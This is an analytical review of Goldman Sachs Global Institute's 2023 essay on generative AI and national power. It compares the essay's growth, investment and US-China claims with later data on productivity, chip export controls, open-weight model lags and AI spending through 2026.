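# The Generative World Order: Goldman Sachs Global Institute's 2023 report on AI and national power

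## The report, its argument and its reception

On 14 December 2023 the American investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The generative world order*, a long essay on artificial intelligence and world politics. In it, Cohen and Lee (2023) argue that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) will shift power among nations, and that governments and companies have only a few years to influence how. The essay appeared a year after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to the technology. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word.

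### The Institute, the authors and the document

The essay appeared under the Goldman Sachs Global Institute's name. According to CNN's *How Goldman Sachs is navigating a more turbulent world*, the bank launched this geopolitical advisory unit to capitalise on clients' demand for information and opinion about world events. The bank's web page, *Global Institute*, describes the unit similarly, but in promotional terms, as offering clients strategic advice on geopolitics, technology and markets, along with "analysis and commercial opportunities".

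Jared Cohen and George Lee run the Institute together. Cohen served on the US Secretary of State's policy planning staff from 2006 to 2010, then worked at Google as its first director of ideas and an adviser to Eric Schmidt, according to the University of Chicago profile *Jared Cohen*. In 2016 he founded Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google's parent company, and in 2022 he joined Goldman Sachs as a partner. Lee used to lead the firm's technology, media and telecom banking group, as the consultancy Metis Strategy notes in its introduction to a podcast interview with the two men.

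*The Generative World Order* is an essay by Cohen and Lee, with three other contributors. Its investment counts come from Stanford University's AI Index, its spending projections from Bloomberg Intelligence and its growth estimates from Goldman's economists. Cohen and Lee add their own expectations, usually introduced by "we expect" or "in our view". They state no method, give no probabilities and do not say what events would prove them wrong. According to a closing disclaimer, the article is not a product of Goldman Sachs Global Investment Research, the division that publishes the bank's economic forecasts, and its views may differ from those of other departments. "Goldman Sachs predicts" is therefore a poor way to cite most of the essay. The exception is the growth estimates, although the essay does not reproduce them completely.

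### The argument

Cohen and Lee begin by contrasting ChatGPT with earlier inventions such as the printing press and the internet, which spread outward from a few places. Leaders in every capital and business centre, they write, got hold of ChatGPT at once. They add that simultaneous access does not make countries equal, since each starts with its own history, capabilities and appetite for risk. This qualification matters more than they acknowledge, because anyone with a browser could try the chatbot, but building one takes computing power ("compute"), mostly from specialised chips. Cohen and Lee themselves describe a world in which those chips are scarce and companies and countries hoard them, so the means to build such tools remained as unevenly spread as before.

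Cohen and Lee infer a shared opportunity from this shared start. For "a few years at most", a period they call the inter-AI years, leaders have the greatest freedom they will ever have to decide what AI will be like and who will control it. After that, they argue, views and strategies will harden. Countries will have chosen their approaches and formed blocs with like-minded countries, norms, values and standards will be built into the technology, and governments and companies will find it expensive to change course. The "generative world order" of the title is the settled arrangement that results.

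The argument depends most on the claim that early choices harden, which is also the claim Cohen and Lee support least. They observe that the Reformation did not immediately follow the printing press, and that few people in the early 2000s could have predicted what social media would do. These examples show that a technology's effects arrive late, but not that the choices shaping those effects close early. Both could be true, since a country may commit itself to a course long before it learns the consequences, but the second claim needs its own argument.

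This argument is easier to make for data centres, chip factories, statutes and alliances, which take years to build and years to undo, than for models, which do not last nearly as long. Cohen and Lee expect "new and even more powerful paradigms" to follow the present ones, perhaps including designs that depend less on the chips the West dominates. Such a change would unsettle much of what had supposedly become fixed. Cohen and Lee never say which parts of the order they expect to be rigid, but they do give a rough timeframe. They wrote "a few years at most" in December 2023, so that period should be nearly over by December 2026.

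### From AI to national power

Cohen and Lee suggest three ways a better chatbot can make a country stronger, though they do not set them out in one place.

The main route from AI to national power is economic. Cohen and Lee suggest that AI's most profound impact may be on growth, and a richer country can pay for more of everything else. But the countries that lead in AI need not be the ones that gain most in productivity. Citing the bank's economists, Cohen and Lee list Hong Kong, Israel, Switzerland, Kuwait and Japan as the five markets that may benefit most, because they have many office workers and good internet access. The list does not include the United States or mainland China, which the essay treats as the two AI superpowers. If power depended only on growth, the list would be hard to reconcile with that view, so the argument also depends on the other routes.

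The Generative World Order gives surprisingly little space to military uses of AI for an essay about the balance of power. Among the developments to watch, it lists unmanned vessels and aircraft, "intelligent" ballistic missiles, and weapons that can find and attack targets, possibly with no human involved. It also cites Israel's use of AI in tanks and fighter aircraft. Elsewhere it concedes that old chips are often good enough for present military purposes, including missile guidance, which weakens the link between leading in AI and winning wars. It does not estimate how much military advantage AI would bring, or to whom.

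The third route is control of either rules or supplies. A large market can write regulations that foreign companies must follow to sell there, as the European Union was then doing with its AI Act, a general law on AI. A country can also influence what models tell their users. The report cites China's wish to shape global narratives and the United Arab Emirates' Arabic-language models. On the supply side, a country may hold a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that so few firms or countries can perform that they can withhold it from others. It can then put pressure on other countries through export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods or technologies abroad. The US was already using them to restrict China's access to advanced chips. This is the route open to what the Institute calls geopolitical swing states, countries that are not great powers but have the means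 and the will to affect world politics.

Four inputs will decide how far the economic promise comes true, according to Cohen and Lee: energy, compute, data and models.

The Generative World Order reports that between 2010 and 2018 the output of the world's data centres rose sixfold while their electricity use grew by only 6%. It argues that AI chips are ending this trend because each new release draws more power. Places with plentiful energy of their own, even remote ones, should therefore attract data centres that would once have been built near customers.

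The report's argument about compute rests on the distinction between training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. It compares training to capital expenditure and inference to the cost of goods sold. In 2023 most of the money went into training. "The Generative World Order" predicts that inference will account for the larger share once people use AI widely, and that a monopoly on the best chips will then matter somewhat less, because less advanced chips can handle inference.

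*The Generative World Order* predicted that data would soon run short. Each generation of language model had been about ten times larger than the last and needed proportionally more data, so one or two more generations might exhaust the open web. Owners of private data would then have something to sell. The last input, the models themselves, could "scale up" into a few very large general models or "scale down" into many smaller ones fitted to particular tasks. The smaller ones are often open-weight models (Cohen and Lee call them "open source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

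All four inputs concern the supply of AI. The essay mentions adoption, and says that in India it requires proper institutions and infrastructure. But it does not count whether ordinary firms reorganise their work around AI among the factors that decide the outcome. Goldman's economists put that question close to the centre of their work.

### The growth estimate

Cohen and Lee write that widespread adoption of AI could add 1.5% to annual productivity growth over ten years and raise world GDP by nearly $7 trillion. The upside case, they write, "carries a remarkable 2.9% total uplift". All three figures come from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a March 2023 paper by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs Research.

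The economists started from a database of the tasks that make up more than 900 American occupations. They judged that AI could take over 13 of 39 types of work activity, up to difficulty 4 on a seven-point scale, and left out jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions, AI could do about a quarter of current work in the US. To estimate the effect on output, they assumed that about 7% of workers would lose their jobs to AI and that most of them would find slightly less productive ones. They assumed that a much larger group would keep their jobs and become more productive, and took the size of this gain from studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. They calculated that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which would double the recent American pace.

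The result depends heavily on the difficulty of the tasks AI can manage. The last column below compounds the annual figure over the ten years.

| Scenario | Example of a task AI can do | Extra growth per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI | Skim a short article for its main point | 0.3 points | about 3% |
| Baseline | Work out the interest cost of financing a building | 1.5 points | about 16% |
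| Much more powerful AI | Analyse the cost of medical care in all US hospitals | 2.9 points | about 33% |

The 2.9 is an annual figure, and "total uplift" is a mistake, or at best very misleading. If 2.9 were a total, the upside case would be far smaller than the baseline and about equal to the most pessimistic scenario in the paper. The word "total" may come from the original chart, where each bar adds up three separate effects. The chart is labelled "annual", and Briggs (2023) showed it again in *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* in November, a month before the essay appeared.

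The report quotes the other two numbers accurately but omits their conditions. The 1.5 points apply to the United States. For the world, Hatzius and colleagues estimated 1.4 points, from which they derived a gain of 7%, or almost $7 trillion. They do not show how they got from one to the other, and simple compounding of 1.4 points over ten years gives about 15%. The ten years start when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology, not with the release of ChatGPT. With the electric motor and the personal computer, the productivity boom began about 20 years after the invention. If adoption took 30 years, the annual boost would be a third as large. "Baseline" here means the middle scenario of an exercise. The economists considered the uncertainty so great that they left the result out of their actual baseline forecasts, which Cohen and Lee do not mention.

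The bank's economists made an actual forecast in a follow-up article, and it was much smaller. They expected AI to have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2034. They kept 1.5 points as the gross effect but subtracted from it for two reasons. Their ordinary forecasts already assumed some technical progress, so adding AI on top would count part of it twice, and productivity growth from other sources had been slowing. Both reasons were in Briggs's slides of November 2023, so the more cautious interpretation was available inside the bank when Cohen and Lee published.

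By late 2026, the predicted investment in AI had arrived without the productivity gains, at least not visibly. Cohen and Lee had cited a forecast of a little over $160 billion in private AI investment worldwide by 2025. Early in 2026, analysts expected the largest cloud companies alone to spend $667 billion that year (Fortune, 2026). The two figures measure different things, but differences in definition cannot account for the whole gap.

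Most of this money has done little for American output so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The effect was small because spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. This is awkward for a theory of national power, since much of the income in the building phase goes to the countries that make the machines. Goldman's own estimate, in its September webcast *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (Goldman Sachs, 2026), is similarly modest, with AI making a net contribution of about 0.1 percentage point to measured US growth.

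These are effects of spending, though, whereas the estimate Cohen and Lee borrowed concerns what workers can produce. Furman calls the signs of an effect on productivity "debatable and not large". Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and at an annualised rate of 3.6% in that quarter alone, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The yearly figure is the better guide because quarterly figures are volatile, and it is above the 1.5% that the economists took as normal in 2023. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, advise against crediting AI with the difference, because the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than the spread of generative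 AI and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

None of this refutes the 1.5-point estimate. If most firms barely use AI, the ten-year period it covers has hardly begun. Goldman economist Elsie Peng studied the computer era and found a slight drag on productivity for four years, no statistically significant gain until after the eighth year, and a peak gain of about 0.6 percentage points in the twelfth. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies this timeline from the release of ChatGPT, which puts the first gains at about 2030 and the peak at about 2034. Peng suggests the gains from computers were delayed because every dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of further investment in software, data systems and reorganisation. The industries that gained most were those that did most to redesign their work.

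Opinion is divided on whether AI investment will eventually pay off. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, still expects it to raise productivity, while Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo sees "zero financial payoff" so far outside the technology sector. Even in the bank's optimistic view, most of the gains come in the 2030s. If the window of the inter-AI years closes after a few years, governments must make their lasting choices about AI well before anyone can measure which economies it has made stronger.

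### Reception

Most of the visible response to the essay is its authors' promotion of its themes. Goldman Sachs' *Commentary*, the Institute's list of its press appearances, includes pieces in *Foreign Policy* and *Harvard Business Review* and several television interviews. In April 2024 Cohen presented the subject in a Goldman Sachs webinar, *How AI Is Affecting the World Order* (2024). Some of the ideas are older than the essay. In March 2023 Lee discussed geopolitical swing states on the Goldman Sachs podcast *Navigating the new geopolitical and technology landscape* (2023), where he told companies that new "kingmakers" would make it harder to decide where to place their bets.

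No independent review of the essay has come to light, and it is unclear how often academic, think-tank or government papers cite it, so its influence is hard to judge. The closest to scholarly engagement is a talk Cohen gave at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) on generative AI, great-power rivalry and swing states. PRIO invited a professor of international relations and one of its own research professors to join the discussion, but the announcement doesn't show what they thought of his argument. The growth figure did reach the press. One CNBC headline on the Institute's list, "AI could increase growth by 1.5% over the next 10 years", omits the word "annual" and the condition about adoption.

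Goldman Sachs has a commercial interest in the report's argument. It advises clients on geopolitical risk, and its investment bankers offer to help finance the energy and data centres that AI requires. Both businesses benefit from a short window and high stakes. This interest probably shows in the report's choice of subject and its urgency, and it shows openly in the passages on which market participants stand to "capture outsize value" and which companies may be undervalued. It doesn't make the claims false, and the bank is not united behind them, since some of the most deflating figures on AI and growth come from Goldman's own economists. The more practical worry is that nobody is responsible for checking an advisory essay later, as someone would be for a forecast. The disclaimer states that the bank has no obligation to update the text.

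## The United States and China

Cohen and Lee call the US "the preeminent AI power today". They write that China had matched or overtaken the US in many older fields of AI research, but that most new work in generative AI was American and China faced "an uphill battle" in training large language models, "for now". They do not say how far behind China was or when "for now" might end, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with their claim. Testing it requires measuring the gap between the two countries, and several groups now publish such measurements.

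Cohen and Lee also describe the two rivals as each other's most important research partners. They cite a count from Stanford's AI Index, in which US-Chinese collaborations on AI research quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. They concede that the pace has slowed a good deal since then and expect it to slow further. The count ends before the release of ChatGPT and the first American controls on AI chips, so it is little evidence of how the two countries deal with each other over language models.

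### The size of the gap

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so outsiders can test them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. The gap is counted back to the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

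The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has since grown to 93 days and will keep growing by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The comparison is as much between open and closed models as between China and the US. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China leads by about three months among models that anyone can download.

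Most other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an aggregate index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's cybersecurity index to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute reports its own cybersecurity tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

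| Source | Date | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

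Private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity was narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. All of these results support the claim that the US leads. But a lag of three to ten months, three years after the essay, is shorter than the essay's account of China's difficulties would suggest.

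### Censorship

Cohen and Lee attribute China's disadvantage partly to politics. They argue that open societies worry that a model's answers may be false, while the Chinese government worries that they may be true but unwelcome. In April 2023 Beijing proposed that AI-generated content must "embody the Core Socialist Values" and must not incite anyone to overturn the socialist system. The regulations it later issued were somewhat less restrictive.

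Such rules could hold back developers by leaving them less text for training, since censorship limits both what people write and what companies can safely collect. Censorship also creates an engineering problem, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so censors can't approve its output in advance. The risk of breaking the rules may also keep new companies out of the field.

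Cohen and Lee give little evidence for these claims. They cite the draft rules and state that Chinese models "are often trained on smaller, more restricted data sets", but they give no figures and don't compare any models. Their prediction about new companies has proved the least accurate. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, were both founded in 2023, the year of the draft rules.

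The pattern of the gap does not fit the censorship explanation well either. A ban on political content removes little of what a model needs to write software or solve equations, so if censorship were the main handicap, Chinese models should lag most on politics and history and least on technical work. Yet on Epoch's indices they lag further in cybersecurity than in general capability. This is weak evidence, because the two measurements are five months apart and involve different models. It also doesn't show how well Chinese models answer questions about Chinese politics, which capability benchmarks are not designed to measure. Censorship may well make these models less truthful or less attractive to foreign users, but there is little support for the claim that it explains why China trails in capability.

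### Chips

The hardware explanation is that a language model generally improves as its developer adds parameters, data and computation. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, the best known of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. If a government stops a rival country from buying those chips and the machines to make equivalents, the rival's companies must train smaller models, train for longer on slower chips or run fewer experiments, so their models should be weaker.

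The US acted on this reasoning on 7 October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and related technology to China. It coordinated the controls with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines. On 17 October 2023 it tightened the controls with new limits on high-performance chips and on advanced lithography tools, which print circuits onto silicon. Enforcement had gaps from the start. The Dutch controls took effect roughly eight months after the government announced them, and Chinese companies used the time to order more foreign machines. Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that were as advanced as the rules allowed.

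To show that the controls were working, Cohen and Lee report that US semiconductor exports to China fell by 51%, from $6.4 billion to $3.1 billion, between the first eight months of 2022 and the same months of 2023. They call the results "clear," but the figure doesn't measure how much computing power China lost. It covers semiconductors in general, whereas the controls applied only to advanced ones, and it doesn't separate the effect of the controls from changes in demand. It may also leave out the chips that matter most. Export statistics normally count goods that leave a country's own ports, and according to the essay, Taiwan makes 90% of the leading-edge chips that advanced AI needs. An Nvidia chip that went straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer might never have entered the American figures.

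Cohen and Lee name two other developments, besides inference on older chips and new model designs, that could break the link between chips and models. Making models larger might stop improving them much, so a shortage of chips would hurt China less. Advanced packaging, which combines several chips in one unit, might compensate for weaker individual chips.

Developers' purchases suggest that diminishing returns to computing power have not helped China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. The newsletter Interconnects attributes the strength of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, to good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and tools, so China's recent success does not seem to rest on a radically new design. Interconnects also notes that Moonshot had "far, far fewer resources"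 than Anthropic and OpenAI. The essay hardly considers that this kind of efficiency offers a way around the controls.

Huawei, the electronics company that leads China's AI chip design, has chosen an approach similar to advanced packaging. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), the company plans to put more computing power into each chip, connect far more chips into a single fast system, and improve the software that keeps the chips in use.

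### The phone and the A100

The most striking sign of Chinese progress in 2023 was Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC, a state-owned Chinese manufacturer, had made its 7-nanometre processor with foreign equipment already in the country. Cohen and Lee take this as proof that SMIC and HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, could produce hardware "comparable to Nvidia's A100 chip", which is used to train and run AI models.

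The comparison holds for the manufacturing process, because the A100, which dates from 2020, is also a 7-nanometre chip, but the products are very different. A phone processor is small and runs on a battery, while the A100 is many times larger, draws hundreds of watts and relies on stacks of very fast memory that a phone does without. Larger chips are also harder to make, since a single flaw can ruin a chip and a larger chip is more likely to have one. A factory that makes plenty of good phone processors may therefore produce few good AI chips. The Mate 60 Pro showed that the controls had not stopped SMIC from reaching 7 nanometres, but not that China could make a rival to the A100, let alone in quantity.

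Cohen and Lee come close to this point when they ask a better question, whether China could repeat the result without more imports and expand production at an acceptable cost. Huawei now makes AI chips, the Ascend line, but they are weaker than Nvidia's and it makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye multiply the two shortfalls and estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

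### Smuggling, renting and the current rules

American chip export policy has both tightened and loosened since the essay. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington still bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but permits some chip sales under licence.

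The original controls banned the sale of chips to Chinese companies but did not stop them from renting the same chips remotely in data centres outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power that China gets this way in 2026 at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

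That projection came out in October, just before the US moved to close the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explain that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is based in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it through a foreign subsidiary. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to a US company, because US officials see a high risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Department bureau that runs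 export controls says it aims to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

Smuggling is harder to measure. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms. US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. ABC News dates the inquiry to 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that by December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had conceded to Congress that some of its chips had reached China but maintained that Nvidia had not known. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let it happen (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).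 President Trump has suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The controls are difficult to judge because they have had gaps in coverage and uneven enforcement. China's results since 2022 are therefore a poor guide to what strict controls would have done.

### Distillation and China's own controls

Chinese developers can also benefit from American chips without using them, by distilling models trained on those chips. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Cohen and Lee mention the technique only as a way to make models cheaper and do not consider that it might help a rival catch up.

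Distillation is a standard technique, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Parekh (2026) argues in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* that the output of American models, together with smuggled and rented chips, kept Chinese companies close to the frontier.

Distillation is probably only part of the explanation. It would explain why Chinese models follow American ones by a few months, since nobody can copy a model's answers before getting access to it, but imitating published ideas would produce a similar delay. According to Interconnects, Kimi K3 also took first place on one leaderboard for web-interface code, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

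China also has export controls. In 2023 it responded to the American measures by restricting germanium, gallium and graphite, materials in which it had a strong position. In 2020 it had already added several kinds of AI technology, including personalised recommendation algorithms, to the catalogue of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Moonshot and DeepSeek nevertheless publish the weights of leading models for anyone to download, so the controls have not kept China's best language models within the country.

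### Slower or more self-reliant

The case that export controls have slowed China rests on measures of computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, an American data centre and the world's largest, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has abundant energy for such sites but lacks good chips, which Cottier and Bye attribute to the export controls.

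Huang argues that the restrictions could backfire by giving Huawei a protected home market, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports. There are signs of this in Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026), which says that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist, and that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a single site. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wants the US to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both men have a commercial stake, since Huang sells the chips and Amodei competes with the companies that would buy them.

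Part of the disagreement comes from treating controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines as one policy. A ban on chips gives Huawei customers, but Huawei can serve them only if its suppliers have the machines to make enough good chips. Self-reliance was already official Chinese policy before 2022, under the "Made in China 2025" programme, so the controls are not the only reason for it. They seem to have strengthened China's motive to build its own chips while limiting its ability to do so. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia, because the controls restrict its most important ways to grow.

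Cohen and Lee's chip explanation has held up much better than their censorship explanation, but it accounts for China's shortage of computing power better than for the lag in its models. The US has received about seven times as much computing power as China. If capacity doubles every nine months, that difference amounts to roughly two years, far more than the measured lag of three to ten months. Renting, smuggling, distillation and efficient engineering presumably explain much of the discrepancy, although nobody has established how much each contributes.

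The next year or so may help show what drove China's recent progress. According to Parekh, Washington and the American developers moved against smuggling, renting and distillation all at once in November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that China could end up as much as nine months behind. If the gap widens that far on the measures that now show three or four months, China's progress probably depended heavily on American hardware and models. If the gap stays the same while enforcement holds, Chinese engineering and Huawei's chips deserve more of the credit.

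## Companies, governments and the size of models

Washington writes the export rules, but private companies design the chips and build the models. Cohen and Lee consider this division of labour normal. They argue that leadership in AI "does not come primarily from state-led initiatives". Governments contribute a national strategy, secure property rights and predictable rules, while companies and research institutions do the inventing. They cite China as a warning. Its government has cracked down on technology companies since at least 2020, which they believe has made the industry less dynamic.

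American spending fits this picture. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, whereas private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. China fits less well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investors put 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2025, yet Chinese models trail American ones by only three to ten months. Public money may explain part of why the gap is so small, since by one estimate Chinese state investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Cohen and Lee also describe plenty of state action in their report, such as $39 billion in American incentives for domestic chip production. Their claim is more convincing as a description of the US than as a general rule.

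### The nuclear comparison

Cohen and Lee reject proposals to control AI as treaties control nuclear weapons, because companies invent AI. A treaty between governments binds the owners of nuclear weapons, but the most advanced AI belongs to companies, which offer it cheaply to governments and private customers. Cohen and Lee add that nuclear arms control has often disappointed its supporters. Three countries had nuclear weapons in 1957, when the International Atomic Energy Agency began, and nine probably have them today, with about 12,500 warheads between them.

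That history is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without any agreements. Six more countries in 66 years could equally count as a success. The starting date also matters, because the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, when France and China already had them.

The argument about companies is stronger but incomplete. Governments can license and inspect companies, and international inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear power stations. Whether there is anything scarce to inspect matters more. The thousands of chips needed to train a leading model are about as hard to hide or improvise as the equipment for enriching uranium. If that remains true, controls on AI could resemble controls on nuclear material, but the comparison fails if capable models become small and cheap to build. Cohen and Lee reject the comparison,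 but whether they are right depends on how large useful models need to be, which they treat as unsettled.

### Scale up or scale down

Cohen and Lee call the choice between a few very large models and many small ones "the key debate". If models scale up, few companies could afford to build them, so the market would resemble chip manufacturing, where a handful of firms make the most advanced products. Those firms would have great economic and political influence, but governments could readily identify them and supervise their enormous data centres. The cost of complying with regulation, however, would help established firms keep newcomers out.

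If models get smaller, many companies, countries and private groups would have capable models of their own. Power would be less concentrated, but misuse would be harder to stop because regulators would no longer have a short list of suppliers to watch. Cohen and Lee see one safety benefit, since a small model with a narrow purpose can be more predictable and easier to audit.

They regard scale up as "the default assumption", because enlarging models had reliably improved them for a decade. But they also give four reasons to expect the opposite:

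- Small models were already good enough for many tasks.
- Developers can revise and tailor small models more easily.
- Larger models might stop improving much. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expected systems that only predict the next word to reach a plateau in reasoning.
- Developers had already used most of the open web for training, and owners of text and images were objecting to unlicensed use.

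The framework ties a model's size to its openness, though the two can vary separately. Cohen and Lee label the scale-up future "closed-source" and the scale-down future "open source", although they mention elsewhere that small models come in both kinds. Size largely determines who can afford to build a model, while the developer's decision to publish the weights or keep them private determines who can alter it afterwards. A company could publish the weights of a very large model or keep those of a very small one private, and by 2026 companies were doing both.

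### The investment forecast

Scaling up models is expensive, so investment is one test of whether it is happening. The $160 billion that Cohen and Lee cite for 2025 probably comes from a 2023 Goldman Sachs projection of $158.4 billion in private investment, described in Fox Business' *Global investment in AI could near $200 billion by 2025*. The bank's economists also published a broader forecast of about $200 billion, which Goldman Sachs said at the time was based partly on the expected sales of companies that supply AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) later put the total for 2026 at about $1 trillion (despite the "exceed" in its title), but these figures measure different things.

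| Source | Year covered | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business, on Goldman's 2023 forecast | 2025 | Private investment in AI | $158 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 forecast | 2025 | AI investment more broadly | about $200 billion |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | Venture capital and other private funding of AI companies | $345 billion |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | The same, plus acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings | $582 billion |
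| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 estimate | 2026 | Capital expenditure on AI, such as data centres and chips | about $1 trillion |

Cohen and Lee cite a forecast by Goldman's economists that AI investment would grow 72% between 2022 and 2025. The closest comparable figure, Stanford HAI's count of private funding, came to more than twice the total forecast for 2025. In Stanford HAI's data, investment fell in 2023, recovered to $151 billion in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025, so the forecast still looked reasonable in 2024.

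The forecast was less accurate about where the money would go. Goldman's economists expected the US to receive $81.7 billion in 2025, about half the world total, and China $35.6 billion. American companies actually received $285.9 billion and Chinese ones $12.4 billion.

To reach the $1 trillion estimate, the economists took the capital expenditure of the large American cloud companies and other listed firms and subtracted its 2022 level, assuming that nearly all the growth since then was for AI. They then added the spending of the most important private AI companies. They concede that some of their assumptions are hard to verify, but two other methods gave similar totals. On average, the methods give a total of $1.8 trillion invested since 2022 by the end of 2026, more than half of it in 2026 alone.

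Other forecasters also underestimated how fast spending would grow. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 expected capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies to grow by roughly 20%, and both times it grew by more than 50%. The bank's 2023 long-run estimate has held up better so far. Its economists thought AI investment might eventually peak at 2.5% to 4% of American GDP, and they now expect it to reach 2.8% in 2028.

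### Large, small and open

Spending at the frontier looks like scaling up. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the $17 billion a quarter it was earning in late 2026. About half falls due by the end of 2030, and $213.8 billion of the total carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as partners obtaining finance, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic更新招股书*. Even so, very few companies could sign contracts of this size.

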